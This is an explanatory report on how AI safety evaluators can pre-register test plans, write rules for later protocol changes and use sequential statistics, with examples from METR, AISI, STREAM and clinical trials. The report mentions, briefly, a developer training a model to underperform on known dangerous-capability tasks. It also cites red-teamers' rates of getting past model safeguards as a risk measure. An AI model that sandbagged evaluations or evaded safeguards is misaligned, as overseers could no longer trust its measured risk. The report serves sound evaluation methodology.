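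Phase 6 covers the conclusions (6.1), a review of the process (6.2) and the next steps (6.3). In 6.4, the evaluator completes the registration by filing the final report alongside the original plan and explaining every departure from the plan.

The GPT-3 case also shows that a plan can look precise and still leave room for argument. With 100 prompts, a result of 74% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%. The reconstructed plan doesn't specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval had to exceed 70%, so it is unclear whether the result met the target. The plan also had no measure of variety, although most of the generated prompts turned out to concern US politics and Russia. A dated plan would have proved that the 70% target came before the 74% result, but the reconstruction by Carro and colleagues cannot, because they worked backwards from a published paper.

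PREP-Eval is too permissive for a safety conclusion. It lets evaluators revise the analysis plan at 5.1, after a first look at the data, as long as they document the change. Carro and colleagues regard departures as completely acceptable if the evaluator can explain them clearly. Documentation shows readers that a choice came late, but it does not reduce the chance of a false safety conclusion back to 4.7%. Evaluators who expect changes can do better by writing rules for them in advance, as the next section explains. Carro and colleagues also do not explain how to turn results into a release decision, so anyone using PREP-Eval for a safety threshold has to add the decision rule.

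### What result would have changed the conclusion?

A decision rule is informative only if some possible result would have led to a different decision. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) made this one of the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their standard for how developers' published model reports describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society in drafting it.

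Under STREAM's criterion 6(ii), a report earns partial credit for stating what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer had registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, a developer could earn full credit while admitting that it had registered nothing. STREAM grades how openly developers report their evaluations, not how well they run them, so this reading is consistent with its purpose.

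McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example. Before testing, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points;
- testers get past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts;
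- internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

Several of these conditions rest on judgement, but the number that must hold is fixed before testing, so if three hold, the developer cannot decide afterwards that four were necessary.

Published reports have fallen short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None met criterion 6(ii), even partially, and it was one of seven criteria that all three missed. OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how it would combine the results to decide on a higher or lower risk level.

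The grading involved judgement, and all three graders had helped to write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they show what leading developers chose to publish unprompted, not how developers respond to the standard.

Reed and colleagues also describe a test format that hid a difference between two models. OpenAI ran a virology test as ordinary multiple choice, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, later ran it in its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have planned for it. Fixing a format in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the one that gives the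 more comfortable result, but the fixed format may still be a poor one.

### Proving when a plan was written

A plan can show that evaluators did not make their choices late only if readers can trust its date. Evaluators often rely on a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma changes the string, and nobody can feasibly write a different file that produces the same one. A matching hash therefore proves that the file has not changed since someone computed the original hash, but not when they computed it.

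| Where the evidence is kept | What it proves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan in a public registry | The text existed by that date, and anyone can check it | It may reveal too much about the test |
| Full plan with a trusted third party | The same, for readers who trust that party | Readers depend on the party's independence and records |
| Hash in public, plan kept private | The same, once the evaluator releases the plan | The evaluator could publish several hashes and release only the plan that fits |
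| Hash or dated file in the evaluator's own records | The text matches the hash | The evaluator could have written the plan and computed the hash after seeing the results |

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI model that watches a robot arm place a cube in a tray and judges whether the arm succeeded. The paper reports that the protocols for the original tests were dated or locked with hashes on the team's own systems, not lodged in an external registry, which is the weakest kind of proof that they were fixed in advance. The main experiment followed a revised protocol, developed after earlier observations, and the paper does not present it as independent confirmation.

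Guan and colleagues' results nevertheless give some reason to believe the dates. In one registered test, they predicted which kinds of failure the judge would miss as the robot learned. The prediction did worse than a simple baseline, with an error of 0.383 against 0.342. Leaving out one of the eight experimental settings would have reversed that comparison, but they still reported the test as failed. Someone who invented a plan after seeing the results would be unlikely to invent one that they had failed. A result that the evaluator hoped for doesn't give this reassurance, and a developer usually hopes for a result below the threshold.

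Even a public registry cannot show that the evaluator had no data when it filed the plan. An evaluator could run the test first and register the plan afterwards, which Carro and colleagues call covert "post-registration". They suggest that review makes this harder, because an evaluator who has already run the test cannot comply if a reviewer asks for even a small change to the plan. Outside evaluators of AI models have a simpler safeguard. They need access from the developer, whose records should show when it was given. A plan lodged before that date cannot have drawn on results from that model. A developer testing its own model has no such date, because its staff may have been running similar tests throughout training. Its plan is more convincing if an outside party holds it and receives a list of the tests already run.

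### Evidence from heart trials

The best-known evidence that registration changes findings comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to declare that outcome in a public registry beforehand, only 2 (8%) found one.

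This fits the idea that researchers had been choosing their main outcome after seeing which one looked best. But a before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because other things changed around the same time. Routine care for heart disease improved, which left less room for a new drug to show a benefit, and journals adopted stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry co-funding did not predict a positive result. They concluded only that registration and clearer reporting may have contributed to the fall.

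AI safety evaluators face the same temptation to pick a convenient measure as the researchers in these trials did, although a favourable finding for them is usually the absence of a dangerous ability rather than a benefit. Nobody has yet done a comparable before-and-after study of AI safety evaluations, and so few plans are registered that there would be little to compare.

### Time pressure, leaks and vague plans

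Evaluators often object that they have no time to register a plan before a release. Carro and colleagues accept part of this, and advise against using PREP-Eval on very short timelines. But a rushed team makes more of its choices late. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical evaluation that should run ten times. Infrastructure problems spoil three runs, everyone else at the company is ready to launch, and the team reports only five of the seven valid runs. There are 21 ways to choose those five. A plan could have prevented this with one sentence requiring the team to report every valid run.

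Most of the work can be done before the final weeks. Within a programme, the scoring, analysis and decision rule can carry over from one model to the next, so each new model needs only a short supplement. If access comes late, the evaluator can register a narrower claim. AISI estimated in 2024 that its quick automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and that its deepest tests could take several weeks. It considered the quick tests suitable for spotting possible concerns, but not for drawing strong conclusions about what a model can do. An evaluator with four days should therefore plan to report whether the quick tests found possible concerns, not whether the model is below the threshold.

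A detailed public plan can also leak the test. Questions may end up in training data, descriptions of dangerous tasks may help an attacker, and a developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to do badly on them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for plans. An evaluator could publish the scoring method, the decision rule and a hash of the full plan, and give the plan itself to the third party. This would also prevent the evaluator from preparing several plans and revealing only one. Outsiders would still have to trust the third party about the part they cannot read.

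Vagueness is harder to fix, because a vague plan can satisfy every formal requirement. A commitment to "appropriate elicitation" or an "overall assessment of risk" rules out almost nothing. Even a carefully worded rule can be ambiguous, as one in *What Does a Harness Repair?* was. Before testing starts, an evaluator can give the plan and some invented results to two colleagues who did not write it. If they reach different conclusions, the plan needs more work. The evaluator can also check the statistical part by running the analysis code on an older model's outputs.

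Some developers argue that the science is too young for fixed rules, and that experts should weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues partly sympathise, and propose that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, without promising to act on them automatically. This is weaker than a decision rule, since a company could still explain away a result it had said would signal higher risk. But it would have to do so in public, against its own earlier statement. None of the three companies whose reports Reed and colleagues graded had published such a set.

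## How can the rules for later changes be written in advance?

Any evaluation programme that runs long enough will need to change its original protocol. For example, evaluators can be fairly sure that some model will eventually solve nearly all their tasks, even if they don't know which one, so they can decide how to respond before they see its results. A change rule records that decision in advance. It states what in the protocol may change, what triggers the change, who decides, and how the change affects earlier results.

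### The parts of a change rule

The trigger is the event that brings the rule into force. Two people reading the same records should agree on whether it has happened, so a score, a date or a specific kind of software failure works well. The rule also limits what the evaluators may change. But if it only allows them to "revise the task suite" once a model scores 85%, they can still choose new tasks that push the next score up or down.

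A rule must also specify what the decision-maker may know. Someone who has watched a new model attempt 20 candidate tasks could build the test suite from the ten it failed, and the suite would still look reasonable. That cannot happen if the decision-maker knows only how long each task takes an expert and how older models did on it. The rule should also name the decision-maker, since otherwise someone who prefers the likely outcome may claim the right to decide.

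Before a change takes effect, evaluators should check how the new version of the protocol relates to the old one, and the rule should state which result of that check would block the change. The rule should also state whether earlier evaluation results still count, no longer count or need recalculating. Evaluators who decide this case by case might recalculate only the results they find inconvenient.

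Finally, evaluators need a default for events that no rule covers. In the earlier example of a tool that was broken throughout the run, continuing with the old protocol would have led them to clear the model. A safer default is to report the old protocol's results, but not to conclude that the model is below the threshold until the evaluators have amended the protocol and collected new results.

### A hacking test that has become too easy

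The following case is invented. A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least 20% of hacking tasks that would take an expert a week. An evaluator tests each new model on 100 easier tasks, none longer than a day, and treats a model that solves fewer than 85 as below the threshold. The reasoning is that a model which still fails many shorter tasks will rarely complete a week-long one. Once a model solves 85 or more, this reasoning no longer applies, and the suite cannot show whether the model is below the threshold. The evaluator wrote this rule before testing began:

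| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model solves 85 or more of the 100 tasks, after reviewers have checked successes and failures for errors. |
| Permitted change | Add all 50 week-long tasks from the sealed reserve, with the same scoring and number of attempts. Add no others and remove none. |
| Information | The decider may see the model's total score and the results of the check below, but nobody runs the new model on the reserve tasks before the decision. |
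| Decider | The evaluator's head of methods, who does not work on this model's tests. |
| Check | Run all 150 tasks on three earlier models. Go ahead only if each scores within 10 points of its original result on the old tasks. |
| Conclusion | A model that solves 5 or fewer of the 50 reserve tasks is below the threshold. |
| Earlier results | Old scores stand, under the old version number. If an earlier model solves 6 or more reserve tasks, withdraw the conclusion that it was below the threshold. |
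| No rule applies | Report the old protocol's results and draw no conclusion that the model is below the threshold. |

Suppose a new model solves 91 of the original tasks. The three earlier models come close to their old scores and solve none, one and two of the reserve tasks. The head of methods approves the change, and the new model solves 3 of the 50. The evaluator concludes that it is below the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would solve 5 or fewer about 4.8% of the time.

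Now suppose the new model again solves 91 and solves 19 of the reserve tasks, but one of the earlier models, which the evaluator had cleared with a score of 78, solves 11 of the reserve tasks. The new model needs the stronger safeguards, and the evaluator has to withdraw the conclusion about the earlier model. Without a rule, the evaluator might have decided at this point that the reserve tasks were too easy and replaced them. The tasks might in fact be too easy, but the rule forbids replacing them for this decision.

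The second case also shows a weakness in the plan. The 4.8% applies only to models that reach the reserve tasks. A dangerous model that solves 78 of the easier tasks is never given them, and the rule does not limit how often this happens.

The reserve tasks also have to be ready before they are needed. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, so permission to add harder tasks is of little use if nobody has written them and release is three weeks away. The evaluator could set an earlier trigger, such as a score of 60, for starting work on the reserve. The label "week-long" may still be unreliable. METR found that about 80% of its task-length estimates were within a factor of four of the true figure. With the same error, a task labelled as 40 hours could take from 10 to 160 hours.

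### Tiers of testing

Some change rules only allow testing to be increased. In 2024, AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers. Every model starts with Tier 1, a broad set of automated tests. If these suggest a relevant increase in a dangerous ability over the best earlier models, the model moves to Tier 2, which takes one to two weeks. Staff tailor prompts and tools to the model, develop new attack strategies, read individual successes and failures closely, and may bring in expert red-teamers. The model moves to Tier 3 if there is a significant jump in ability or a concerning finding in Tier 2. Tier 3 involves full expert red-teaming and sometimes a study of whether people perform dangerous tasks better with the model's help.

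Tiers save time because most models never need the slower tests. But a dangerous model is identified only if every tier flags it. Suppose Tier 1 flags 80% of dangerous models, and Tiers 2 and 3 each flag 95% of those that reach them. The scheme then catches 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 72%, of dangerous models. Making Tier 3 perfect would raise this only to 76%, because Tier 1 misses a fifth of them.

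AISI recognised this risk and treated how well lower-tier results predict higher-tier ones as an open scientific question. Moving models up a tier on weaker evidence is one way to reduce the risk. In the earlier 100-task example, a model at the 20% threshold solved only 10% of the tasks with a poor setup, and a cut-off of 13 cleared it about 88% of the time. If five successes were enough to move it to the next tier, Tier 1 would miss it only 2.4% of the time. This would require more testing, because a model with half that ability, which would solve 5% of the tasks under the same poor setup, would move up about 56% of the time.

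A trigger that compares each model with its predecessor can also miss slow growth. If every new model scores 3 points higher than the last, no single jump is large, but the fifth model is 15 points above the starting point. Evaluators can guard against this by adding a fixed score that always sends a model to Tier 2. They could also run Tier 2 on a random sample of the models that Tier 1 clears, which would show how often Tier 1 misses something.

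### METR's bridging runs

When the test itself changes, evaluators need to know how much of a new score comes from the new version. METR's revision of its time-horizon suite in January 2026 was complicated because METR changed part of the suite and, at the same time, replaced the software that runs it. It moved from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect, AISI's open-source one. It ran five models on the old suite in both systems, and three of them on the revised suite in both systems as well. For those three, this gives every combination of suite and software:

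| Time horizon, in minutes | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | Revised suite, Vivaria | Revised suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the revised suite added 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect. The new software subtracted 16 minutes on the old suite and added 3 on the revised one. If METR had compared only the first column with the last, it would have seen a rise of 25 minutes and could not have told whether the software had any effect. The confidence intervals for o3 all overlap, so some of these differences may be chance. METR also compared the scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. It concluded that the changes to the suite and random variation explained most of the overall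 change, and the software relatively little.

The revision made the test more precise for strong models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one.

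The effect on the trend was harder to interpret. The shorter doubling time since 2023 raised estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold, but the old and new trends used slightly different sets of models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not rerun the earliest models, so both trends used the same old figures for them.

METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it called a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It said that most of the old tasks it changed or dropped had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit, and these were sensible reasons. But a rule for changes could have set the mix of subjects and task lengths before anyone knew how that mix would affect the trend.

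The choice of tasks affects METR's time horizon trend more than some choices of analysis do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the times people took. Each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas METR's January revision shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21%. Individual horizons were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

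Readers can easily mistake a revised estimate for news about the world. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, told people who follow AI that the most relevant news was how much faster estimated progress had become. Readers can check, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new versions side by side, with a dated list of updates.

Bridging runs depend on access to old models. METR ran two models on the new tasks in the old software because their developers withdrew them before METR could run them in the new system. A change rule should therefore list the models that evaluators will use for comparison, and evaluators should arrange to keep access to them.

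### What a version number should record

METR called its revised suite version 1.1, which fits the numbering scheme of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science fairly well. Under the same scheme, the March 2026 correction to METR's statistical model would count only as a bug fix, even though it changed recent models' horizons, because the scheme classifies edits by kind rather than by how much they change the results.

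The Network separately asks evaluators who refine a protocol to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A change rule can link this record to the version number. For example, any change that moves a comparison model's score by more than 5 points, even a bug fix, could require a new first figure in the version number. Evaluators would then know not to plot results from before and after the change on one trend line without a bridging run.

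### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have a more formal version of the same idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a device that contains AI submit a predetermined change control plan when applying to sell it. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA's final guidance (2024) calls the second part the "Modification Protocol". According to the National Law Review, this protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and release the update for each change.

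Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* says the maker may make only the changes in the plan, and only in the way the plan describes. Anything else still needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

These plans govern changes to a device, not to a test. A device maker can use a test to judge whether an update works. For example, a company that retrains software for reading chest X-rays can try the old and new versions on the same images and see which one misses fewer tumours. An AI evaluator who changes the test itself has no such fixed standard. The closest substitute is a group of older models whose abilities the evaluator already knows fairly well, so the evaluator's plan has a bridging run where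 the FDA's plan has a performance evaluation.

The three-part structure and the strict boundary around what the plan permits both carry over well. Mondaq reports that makers must assess the impact of their changes both individually and cumulatively, a requirement that the invented hacking rule lacks. Suppose an evaluator accepts any scoring change that moves results by less than 3 points. Five changes that each lower scores by 2 points would all qualify, but together they could lower a model's score by 10. The evaluator should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the one before it.

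A device maker needs the FDA to authorise its plan, and the FDA can refuse. AI evaluation does not automatically have this check, because the evaluator who writes a change rule may also approve it.

### Gates in the "Instrument Effects" study

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, used rules of this kind in a series of small experiments and recorded where the practice fell short. An AI model played a text adventure and had to declare whether its quest was complete. The game software held the correct answer, so scoring needed no judge. Bronder kept the model the same and varied the test to find out how much the model's apparent honesty depended on the test's design.

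Each series had a "gate", a document that set out the decision rules, the grounds for excluding data and the consequences of certain results. Bronder committed it to the project's code repository before reading the results. Any later departure had to be logged with a reason, and an unlogged one voided the gate. This rule gives researchers good reason to log even small departures.

The first gate included a working rule for later changes. Bronder ran four versions of the game ten times each and counted a version as stable if at least eight runs had the same outcome. Only one version was stable, so, as the gate had specified, the second series used at least ten runs of each version and analysed the spread of outcomes instead of relying on single runs.

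The second series also changed the answers that the model could give. In the first, a model that stopped had to declare the quest either complete or unreachable. In the second, it could also declare it incomplete. Bronder carried the four original games over unchanged, which allowed a direct comparison:

| Outcome, out of 40 games | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22 | 7 |
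| Unreachable | 16 | 0 |
| Incomplete | Not available | 28 |
| Ran out of moves | 2 | 5 |

The unchanged games, unlike the totals alone, indicate that the new answer is a far more likely explanation for the difference than the model having become much more cautious between the two series. This does not prove it, because the company hosting the model could have altered it in between. To rule that out, Bronder would have had to run both versions of the test in the same period, as evaluators should in a bridging run.

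The gates were not equally strict. Bronder drafted the first while its run was under way, though before reading any of the output. The second entered the repository 18 seconds before the main run started, but Bronder completed its formal approval afterwards. Only the third went through the full approval procedure before launch, including an audit by a separate instance of the AI model that led the analysis. Each run's log records which version of the code it used, so backdating a gate would mean forging the logs too. However, no third party held the gates, and Bronder was responsible for enforcing them, so a departure that left no trace in the files would have gone unpunished.

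### What no rule can foresee

Evaluators cannot write a rule for a specific error they don't know about, but they can commit in advance to applying any correction to every model, publishing the results before and after, and recording when and how someone found the error. For example, METR could not have written a rule for one error in its time-horizon method, which fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR explains that this tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

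Bronder's study also had an unforeseen fault. The second AI model, which translated the player's messages into game moves, recorded "But I do not halt yet" as a decision to stop. An audit found that 11 of the 256 recorded stops in the third series were either translation errors or ambiguous. Bronder published the results with and without them. Excluding them moved one of the three narrative styles from joint highest to lowest in its rate of firm claims, but did not change the main findings. Publishing both sets of results works when few cases are in dispute. If the two counts had supported opposite conclusions, publishing both would have been honest but would not have shown which conclusion was right.

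New abilities can also call for a different kind of test. In November 2026, METR updated its measurements again in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. A rule for adding longer tasks with automatic scoring would not cover tasks that need human judgement. To add those, the evaluators would have to amend the protocol before running the models whose results the amendment affects.

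### Why vague triggers fail

A rule can cover an event and still leave evaluators free to decide whether it has happened. Saturation is a useful idea but a poor trigger, because evaluators can disagree about whether a test still distinguishes the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One evaluator could call the suite saturated because the upper limit was so uncertain. Another could say it still separated Opus 4.6 from the previous leader, whose estimate was half as long. If the rule allows either reading, evaluators can pick the one that leads to the result they prefer. AISI's trigger for deeper testing, "concerning or surprising findings", gives evaluators similar discretion.

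A numerical threshold removes most of this freedom. METR could have promised to add longer tasks whenever the upper end of a leading model's confidence interval was more than four times the estimate. The old suite would have met this condition with Claude Opus 4.5, at 4.4 times, and the revised suite with Opus 4.6, at 5.5 times. But four is a threshold chosen with hindsight. An evaluator choosing in advance might have picked ten, and neither result would have met that condition.

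Evaluators who set a precise limit also need to specify what they will do when it is passed. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The notice helped readers judge how far to trust the figures, but it did not commit METR to a particular change once models passed the limit.

Some triggers will always need judgement. For instance, no score can show that a newly discovered attack technique has made a hacking suite unrealistic. The rule can still name two security experts and require a review of the tasks if either states in writing that this has happened. That expert may be wrong, but a dated statement shows when they reached that view and whether they had already seen the model's results.

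## Which statistical methods allow a test to be changed midway?

Change rules like those described above keep the new model's detailed results from whoever decides on a change. But evaluators sometimes want the results to influence the test. Halfway through, a model may look almost certain to pass, or the planned number of tasks may look too small to support a conclusion. Medical statisticians have developed methods that let researchers act on such interim results while keeping the chance of a false conclusion below a limit set at the start.

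The earlier 100-task test can illustrate all of them. Its null hypothesis is that the model can solve at least 20% of the tasks. A model passes if it solves 13 or fewer, which a model exactly at 20% would do 4.7% of the time. The p-value is the chance that a model exactly at the 20% threshold would solve as few tasks as the tested model did, or fewer. A small p-value is therefore evidence of safety.

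### Planned looks that share one error budget

In a group-sequential design, the evaluator analyses the results at several planned points and may stop at any of them. Suppose the evaluator tests the results at the 5% level after 50 tasks and again after 100. The cut-offs would be 5 and 13 successes, and a model at the threshold would pass at least one of the tests about 7.7% of the time.

Alpha spending prevents this by treating the 5% as a budget. The evaluator chooses a function α(*t*), which starts at 0 and rises to 5% when all the tasks are complete, and sets the cut-offs so that at every look

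P(a model at the threshold has passed by now) ≤ α(*t*),

where *t* is the fraction of tasks completed. With α(*t*) = 0.05*t*², the budget at the halfway point is 1.25%. A cut-off of 3 out of 50 uses 0.57%, while a cut-off of 4 would use 1.85%, so the evaluator has to choose 3. The final cut-off can then stay at 13, because the total error is 4.9%. The early look costs almost nothing here, and a model with a true rate of 5% would pass at the halfway point about three times in four.

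The evaluator has to fix the spending function in advance, but can change the timing of the looks for reasons unrelated to the results. If the developer asks for an interim finding after 40 tasks, the budget at that point is 0.8% and the cut-offs become 2 and 12. Adding a look because the model has just failed ten tasks in a row would break the guarantee. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent.

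Pocock used the same strict significance level for every analysis of the accumulating data. With five equally spaced analyses, as in his lymphoma example, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

Stopping early distorts the estimated success rate even when the test keeps its intended error rate. Models with a true success rate of 10% that pass at the halfway point solve an average of 4.8% of the first 50 tasks, because only those that happen to score low stop there. An evaluator who stops early can report that the model is below the threshold, but should not report the raw score as its true success rate.

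### Combination tests

A group-sequential design lets evaluators stop early, but to redesign the rest of the test in response to what they have seen, they need a method such as a combination test. Bauer and Köhne (1994) proposed dividing a study into stages, calculating a separate p-value from each stage's new data, and combining the p-values by a rule chosen beforehand. *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method* describes their use of a rule devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which for two stages rejects the null hypothesis if the product *p*₁*p*₂ is small enough.

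The cut-off follows from a short calculation. If the null hypothesis is true, and the two p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the product is at most *c* in two cases. Either *p*₁ is already at most *c*, or *p*₁ is larger and *p*₂ is at most *c*/*p*₁. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(*p*₁*p*₂ ≤ *c*) = *c* + ∫ (from *c* to 1) (*c*/*p*₁) d*p*₁ = *c*(1 − ln *c*).

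This equals 5% when *c* is about 0.0087.

Suppose the model solves 7 of the first 50 tasks, so *p*₁ is 0.190. The evaluator thinks another 50 tasks would be too few and draws 80 new ones. For the model to pass, *p*₂ must be at most 0.0087/0.190, or 0.046. The model passes if it solves 9 of the 80 (*p*₂ = 0.029) but fails if it solves 10 (*p*₂ = 0.056). The evaluator could have chosen 30 or 200 new tasks instead, even after seeing the first result, because *p*₂ is calculated from only the new tasks and takes their number into account.

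Researchers have used this rule when they knew too little to plan a whole trial. *Sedation in the intensive care unit with remifentanil/propofol versus midazolam/fentanyl* describes a trial in which researchers analysed the first 30 patients to estimate the size and variability of the difference between treatments. The trial's statistician then set the second stage at at least 40 patients, and in the final analysis the researchers compared the product of the two stages' p-values with 0.0087.

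A combination test can also include early stopping. *C-REGS 2*, the plan for a medical study, would stop with success if *p*₁ was 0.0299 or less, stop as futile if it was 0.3 or more, and otherwise continue and apply the 0.0087 rule. In the AI example, 4 or fewer successes out of 50 would clear the model at once, 8 or more would end the test without clearing it, and 5 to 7 would lead to a second stage. The early pass contributes 2.99 percentage points to the error rate and the second stage adds 0.0087 × ln(0.3/0.0299), or 2.01 points, for a total of 5%. The evaluator must obey the futility limit, because continuing whenever *p*₁ was above 0.0299 would raise the total to about 6%. Agreeing to a developer's request for a second stage after 9 successes would therefore mean accepting a higher error rate than the plan allowed.

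Another way to combine the stages is the inverse normal rule, used in *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs*. It converts each stage's p-value to a z-score (a number of standard deviations) and adds the scores with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, the model passes if (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 is at least 1.645. After 7 successes out of 50, a model that solved 10 of the 80 new tasks would pass under this rule but not under Fisher's. Both rules are valid, but an evaluator who picks between them after seeing the second result is again choosing the analysis that gives the preferred answer.

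### The conditional error principle

Combination tests have to be in the plan from the start, but the conditional error principle allows a test to be changed midway even if its plan had no interim analysis. Müller and Schäfer developed the principle in this general form in 2001 and 2004, building on work by Proschan and Hunsberger. According to *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020), the redesigned trial's error rate, given the data so far, must not exceed that of the original design given the same data.

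Suppose a one-sided 5% test is half complete, and the results so far give a z-score of 1.0 in the direction of safety. For the 100-task test, that is about 7 successes out of 50. Under the original plan, both halves count equally, and the model passes if

(*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 ≥ 1.645.

With *z*₁ = 1.0, the second half must produce a *z*₂ of at least 1.645 × √2 − 1.0, which is 1.326. For a model at the threshold, *z*₂ follows a standard normal distribution, so the chance of this, called the conditional error, is about 9.2%. The evaluator may now replace the plan for the second half with any valid test of the same claim on new tasks, at a significance level of up to 9.2%.

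A 5% test can end with a 9.2% one because the 5% is an average over every result the first half could have produced. The conditional error is far below 5% when the first-half results go against clearing the model, and higher when they favour clearing it. The average cannot rise above 5% if the redesigned test's error rate never exceeds the conditional error for the first-half result that occurred.

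For counts, the evaluator can calculate the error exactly. Suppose a model solves 7 of the first 50 tasks, and the original plan would pass it if it solved 6 or fewer of the other 50. A model at the threshold would do that 10.3% of the time. If the evaluator replaces those 50 tasks with 80 new ones, a cut-off of 11 is allowed, because a model at the threshold would solve 11 or fewer 10.1% of the time, which is below 10.3%.

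The principle does not help once a test has failed. After 12 successes in the first 50 tasks, the conditional error is about 0.02%, and from the 14th success onwards it is zero. The evaluator in the earlier example who finished all 100 tasks with 15 successes and wanted to add 50 more tasks therefore had no conditional error left for them.

*Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) says researchers can use the principle at any point before the final analysis, although adding unplanned looks at the data usually reduces a trial's ability to detect a real effect. They also need a complete original plan. If the plan does not specify how to count a crashed attempt, nobody can calculate the model's chance of passing under it. *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) avoids this difficulty by having researchers specify in advance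 the conditional error for every possible interim result.

### E-values, which allow stopping at any time

An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, whenever that hypothesis is true. Large winnings are then evidence that it is false. To test a success rate of at least 20% against an alternative of 10%, the evaluator starts with 1 and multiplies after every task:

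- by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 if the model succeeds;
- by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 if it fails.

When the product reaches 20, the evaluator may stop and call the model below the threshold.

For a model with a true rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, so the product stays the same on average. For a more capable model, the average multiplier is below 1. The expected product when the evaluator stops is therefore at most 1, whatever the stopping rule. Let *q* be the chance that the product ever reaches 20, and suppose the evaluator stops as soon as it does. The expected product is then at least 20*q*, because the product is never negative. So 20*q* ≤ 1, and *q* is at most 5%. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and the bound holds even if the evaluator checks after every task and didn't fix the length of the test in advance.

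A model that fails every task passes after 26 tasks, and each success cancels out nearly six failures. A model with a true success rate of 10% needs about 83 tasks on average and one with a true rate of 5% needs about 40, although an unlucky run can take much longer. Being able to stop early requires a stricter standard. A model still being tested at 100 tasks needs 10 or fewer successes to pass at that point, compared with 13 or fewer in the fixed test.

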